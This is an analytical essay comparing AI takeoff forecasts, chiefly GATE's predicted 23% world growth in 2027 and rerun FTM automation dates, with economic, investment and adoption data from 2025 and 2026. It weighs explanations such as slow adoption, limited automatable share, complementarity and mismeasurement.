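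Investors may be patient for some time. In the discussion of *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)*, one participant points out that investment in AI can increase even if total output stays level, as long as AI gets a larger share of that output. Davidson similarly notes that AI could greatly increase chip production without much affecting some other parts of the economy. But AI's share can't rise forever, and investors may want to see customers before it reaches any physical limit.

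Davidson's simple calculation, which assumes AI gives no help with research, allows a rough estimate of how much poor sales could delay developers. Developers cross one of the gap's four powers of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for training. They cross the other three in seven and a half years, at about 0.4 powers of ten a year. About 0.1 of that 0.4 comes from spending on chips, which grows 22% a year. If poor sales stopped that growth but research continued as before, the three powers of ten would take ten years instead. The delay would be longer if developers also had to cut research, or if spending mattered as much as it did in the decade before Davidson's study, when it contributed about half the growth in effective training compute.

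In GATE, the planner pays for chips and research out of total output, whoever produces it. Slow adoption would therefore have little effect on investment in the first years, except that the planner would value AI somewhat less. Later the planner would have less to invest, because output would be smaller than if organisations used AI at once. Private investors could react much earlier. If they pay for larger training runs only out of revenue, every year that customers spend installing the current models can also delay the next ones.

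## How the forecasts compare with the economy of 2025 and 2026

GATE's planner spends trillions of dollars on AI in the first year because it doesn't wait for sales, and growth rises sharply soon afterwards. With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, confirmed the figure in June 2025 and called it extremely unlikely. By December 2026, nearly two years of data on growth, investment and the use of AI were available for comparison.

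### What produces the 23%

Potlogea and Ho trace the result to how fast AI labour can multiply compared with the human workforce. On their chart, growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, but it can exceed 30% only once AI can do 50% to 70% of them. The figure for 2027 therefore implies that AI will be able to do roughly 30% of the world's work by then, including manual work.

According to the ceiling formula, if growth would otherwise be 3% and AI is plentiful, AI would have to take over about a tenth of all work within a single year to raise growth to 23%. That assumes displaced workers move freely to other tasks. If they can't, AI would have to take over about a sixth.

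Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying broad patterns and calls the model's numbers "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". Potlogea and Ho are wary of adding obstacles to a model until its growth looks normal, because a modeller can force almost any result that way. That is a good reason not to choose an obstacle for its effect on the result, but modellers can estimate some obstacles, such as a delay in adoption, from data on firms.

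### Two economists' objections

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the GATE paper barely changed Fradkin's estimate and left Benzell slightly more sceptical. Both thought very powerful AI might well arrive soon but doubted it could raise output so quickly.

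Benzell imagined that human-level AI arrived the next day. He guessed that without new robots it could do about a quarter of all work, the part that people can do remotely, and that 20% growth would require AI to take over practically all of that remote work by 2027. Under GATE's formula, AI would have to take over only a tenth of all work, but that is still two-fifths of Benzell's estimate of remote work, in one year.

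They also found GATE hard to slow down. Lowering the gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.4 delayed the jump in growth only from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings Benzell could find, the simulated world economy still grew by 10% in 2030. He thought a tool for comparing scenarios should be able to produce a scenario without a takeoff.

Fradkin questioned what automating a task is worth. Software transcribes his and Benzell's podcast, but without it they would probably have no transcript, so it saves them hardly any labour. Benzell objected that GATE gives every pair of tasks the same substitution parameter, and asked how anyone would estimate it for clipping a hedge and pouring a latte. He advised users to choose a lower value than they would for an average pair, because the few tasks that nothing can replace limit economic growth.

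He objected mainly to how GATE handles saving. Full automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, and investment would then depend on how much those owners save. GATE instead has a single household that plans for everyone, and Benzell had urged Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate directly. Addressing some of the other objections would make growth in the model faster. For example, GATE leaves out the possibility that AI could make existing machines more efficient, such as by deciding when to heat a warehouse. Both economists credited the model with putting technologists' assumptions in a form that economists can dispute.

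### The FTM with newer inputs

With Davidson's original settings, the FTM's forecast for full automation was around 2040. A rerun with data from early 2025 moved it to around 2030. One change raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. Physical compute for the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year.

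The rerun also changed the starting point. It assumed that the best AI of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that developers had trained it with about 10^27 effective FLOP. It kept a millionfold gap in effective FLOP between automating 1% and 100% of tasks. Full automation then takes 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP instead of 10^36.

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
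| Faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The aggressive scenario gave 2026, the central one 2027 or 2028 and the conservative one 2035, with an average of about 2030. Only the central and conservative scenarios assumed that growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency would slow.

The 2.5% is a guess based on little data, but it has little effect on the date. If AI could do only 1% of research tasks, full automation would take five times as much compute, and at 12-fold growth a year developers would reach that about eight months later. The date depends far more on the growth rate. At the old rate of 2.5-fold a year, the same fivefold increase would add nearly two years.

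In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026. That is clearly wrong if people still had to steer or contribute to 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes in October. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by the same date. Whether it can depends on whether tasks done with human help count, because AI wrote three-quarters of Google's new code but made only about an eighth of DeepMind's code changes without human help.

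The central scenario also included mass layoffs in some industries during 2026, which employers would openly attribute to AI. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds no widespread displacement, and few firms say AI played a major role in cutting staff. The forecast of what AI could do has therefore been more accurate than the forecast of its effect on jobs. Neither the rerun nor the original FTM includes a delay between training an AI and using it.

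### Growth and productivity

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the official figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so output grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. These rates vary widely from quarter to quarter. In 2025, the rate was 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

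Investment was one of the main reasons for the faster growth. Building a data centre counts as output before its chips are in use. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is adding to the supply of labour.

Output per hour of work is a better measure. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher number because it compares the third quarter with the second and expresses the change as an annual rate. Together, the two figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6% over the preceding three quarters. The 3.6% figure was published before BEA revised output upward, so BLS may raise it.

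World growth has stayed close to its usual rate. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that in December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2027 was 3.4%, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). World output is roughly $110 trillion, so GATE's 23% growth would add about $25 trillion in 2027, compared with $3.6 trillion under the OECD's forecast.

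The OECD estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points if people use it more widely and intensively. The top of that range would be a large gain by ordinary standards, but it is about a thirtieth of the extra growth in GATE.

### Investment in AI

Actual investment in AI in 2025 was already far below the level GATE calculated as optimal. Potlogea and Ho report that the best choice for the model's planner was to invest $25 trillion in AI that year, or 24% of world output. (The March announcement of *GATE* gave 20%.) The big AI firms had spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, less than a hundredth as much. Potlogea and Ho compare the $25 trillion with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project, whose total covers several years. Even if annual spending on computing had grown fivefold since 2024, to $1 trillion, it would be a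 twenty-fifth of the model's figure.

The 23% forecast therefore assumes that the world invests over a hundred times as much in AI as it actually did at the model's start date. If growth in 2027 is about 3%, the planner's spending will be the first assumption to question, ahead of how GATE turns AI labour into output.

Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the difference. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed the model's 2025 investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered it to about 15% of world output, still around 80 times actual spending in 2024. They suggest that investors may also expect regulation or high taxes, worry about the cost of robots, or find it hard to believe in such a large change.

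Adoption delays don't account for the whole gap either. In the earlier example, a five-year delay reduced a newly automatable task's value to the planner by at most a third, which would reduce investment, but not by a factor of a hundred.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it, since a model that is so far off on actual investment may also be wrong about the returns.

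### How much people use AI

Four sources provide evidence on the adopted share. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classifies the tasks that people and businesses give to Claude. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives by academics and central bank economists. The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) reports the results of a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of the public. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at companies that use Claude.

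| Source | Sample | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, plus business use through Anthropic's programming interface | Which tasks do users give Claude, and do they hand over the whole task? | 77% of business uses are automation, against about half on Claude.ai | The make-up of the adopted share, but not its size |
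| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Does the firm use AI, and with what effect? | 69% of firms use it; nine in ten executives report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years | How many firms have adopted AI for anything |
| ECB, in The Brussels Times | About 20,000 people in 11 countries | Do you use AI at work, and how much time does it save? | 52% of workers use it, up from 26% in 2024; the median user saves three hours a week | The adopted share, roughly |
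| Anthropic | 66 interviews at 58 companies | How is AI changing your work? | Few layoffs but less hiring; the most valuable uses often meant reorganising jobs | How adoption happens inside firms |

None of these measures the share of work that AI could automate. Measuring that share requires giving AI the work and judging the result, as the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects.

The surveys show that AI use is widespread but light. Two-thirds of the executives use AI regularly, but their use averages only 1.5 hours a week. According to Xinhua, the OECD finds that fewer than 10% of people use AI at work every day, and that most firms with AI haven't reorganised their processes around it. The fittings firm would count among the 69% if one manager used a chatbot to write letters while the four clerks kept matching invoices by hand.

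The ECB's figures allow a rough estimate of the adopted share. The three hours that the median user saves are nearly 8% of the working week, so if that user is typical, AI saves about 4% of all working time. The share of workers who use AI rose by 26 percentage points in two years. At the same saving per user, that adds about 1% of working time a year. For growth of 23%, AI would have to take over work about ten times as fast. The yearly estimate relies on users' own reports of the time they save, and it leaves out any increase in what earlier users save.

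Workers who save three hours and executives who see no effect on productivity can both be right. The saved time may go into longer breaks or more careful work, which an executive wouldn't notice. The executives were also looking back over three years that began when few people used AI. For the next three years, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees, however, expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

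Claude's users are not typical of the workforce, and 36% of the conversations in Appel and colleagues' sample were about computing and mathematics. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. This shows existing users delegating more, but conversation data can't measure how much work people still do without AI.

### Possible reasons for the gap

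**The predicted effects may not be due yet.** With compute growing at its actual pace, GATE's curve predicts almost no effect on output so far. Even with the maximum boost from inference, AI learns no new tasks until the largest training run has grown about 230-fold. At 12-fold growth a year from the start of 2025, that happens in spring 2027. Without the boost, AI learns no new tasks until mid-2029.

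After that point, each year at the same pace would add about 16 percentage points to the automatable share. If there were enough chips and firms adopted AI immediately, output would grow by more than a third each year. Ordinary growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore not evidence against this part of GATE, but ordinary growth in 2030 would be, provided compute had kept growing 12-fold. Writing down such a date in advance would make it harder to explain away a failed forecast by raising the compute it requires.

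The flat part of GATE's curve fits the output figures better than it fits the surveys. The curve shows AI learning no new tasks before 2027, but half the workers in the ECB's survey already use it. Something other than timing must explain why such widespread use has had little effect on output.

**Slow adoption** fits the surveys best. It predicts that firms with access to the same AI will get very different results, depending on when they installed it and how far they reorganised. It also predicts that use will keep growing for years even if AI stops improving. Yotzov and colleagues find more use at younger firms, which have fewer old procedures to change. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni,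 2026) finds that small and medium-sized firms lag in every country studied.

Colajanni also finds higher labour productivity where more firms use AI, especially for image recognition and automating processes. But this may be because productive firms adopt AI sooner. A better test would be to offer a random half of a group of firms free help with installing the same AI, then compare the two halves' output after two or three years.

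Appel and colleagues found that the price of running AI had little influence on which tasks businesses automated. The tasks businesses sent to Claude most often tended to cost more. Giving the model the right information was the harder problem for complicated work, and may require a firm to modernise its data first. GATE omits adoption costs of this kind.

Slow adoption can explain the modest growth without any change to GATE's substitution parameter. If AI did 4% of all work and could supply unlimited amounts of it, output could rise by at most 7% under the ceiling formula, or 4% if displaced workers couldn't move to other work. Spread over several years, a gain of that size would be hard to see in quarterly growth figures that range from 0.1% to 4.3%.

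**A small automatable share** would have the same effect on output. Benchmarks usually supply clear instructions and complete files, so AI may do well on them and still fail at most real work. In that case, even firms that have reorganised thoroughly would probably keep people on most tasks because the AI's results aren't good enough. Appel and colleagues' finding that ability matters more than price fits this explanation too.

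Growth figures alone don't show whether AI can automate only a small share of tasks or firms are slow to adopt it. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an online version of Korinek and colleagues' model, has separate settings for how capable AI becomes and how extensively people use it. Output in 2030 could be similar whether few firms use highly capable AI or most firms use weaker AI. To find out which factor is limiting growth, researchers could give AI and people a random sample of a firm's tasks, along with its real, untidy records, and have managers judge the results without knowing who or what produced them. If the firm used AI for 5% of its tasks, a pass rate of 50% would mean that slow adoption was the problem, while a pass rate of 6% would mean that the problem was what the AI could do.

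**Strong complementarity** means that AI's work depends on tasks that people still do. If it holds, AI's output should grow faster than people can check it, make decisions about it and deliver it, and those people should become more valuable. The clearest case comes from an AI developer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, but their attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

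Slow adoption can't explain a bottleneck at a company that has rebuilt its work around AI. In GATE, adding six agent hours to every human hour would multiply the labour on the tasks AI can do by seven. Wilmers and colleagues' evidence suggests that many of those agent hours are worth much less. Complementarity probably doesn't limit most other firms yet, because an executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week has no backlog of its output to read. It should matter more as adoption spreads. Its effects may be visible in wages, which should rise fastest in the jobs that agents make more valuable but can't do themselves.

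Mismeasurement could hide part of the gain. Official output statistics miss many improvements in quality, and Benzell thought growth could plausibly reach 20% in 2027 only if digital services improved dramatically and the statistics recorded it. Fradkin raised another possibility, the productivity J-curve. When a new technology arrives, firms spend time redesigning their work. The statistics count those hours but not the improved organisation, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later.

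For the 23% growth that GATE predicts to appear as 3%, statisticians would have to miss about a sixth of the year's output. An error of half a percentage point is much more plausible, and would equal most of the gain that the OECD hopes for. Surveys of firms' spending on training, data and reorganisation could show how much of this investment the official figures leave out. If the J-curve is the explanation, the firms that spent most on reorganising in 2025 and 2026 should show unusually fast productivity growth a few years later, even without buying better AI.
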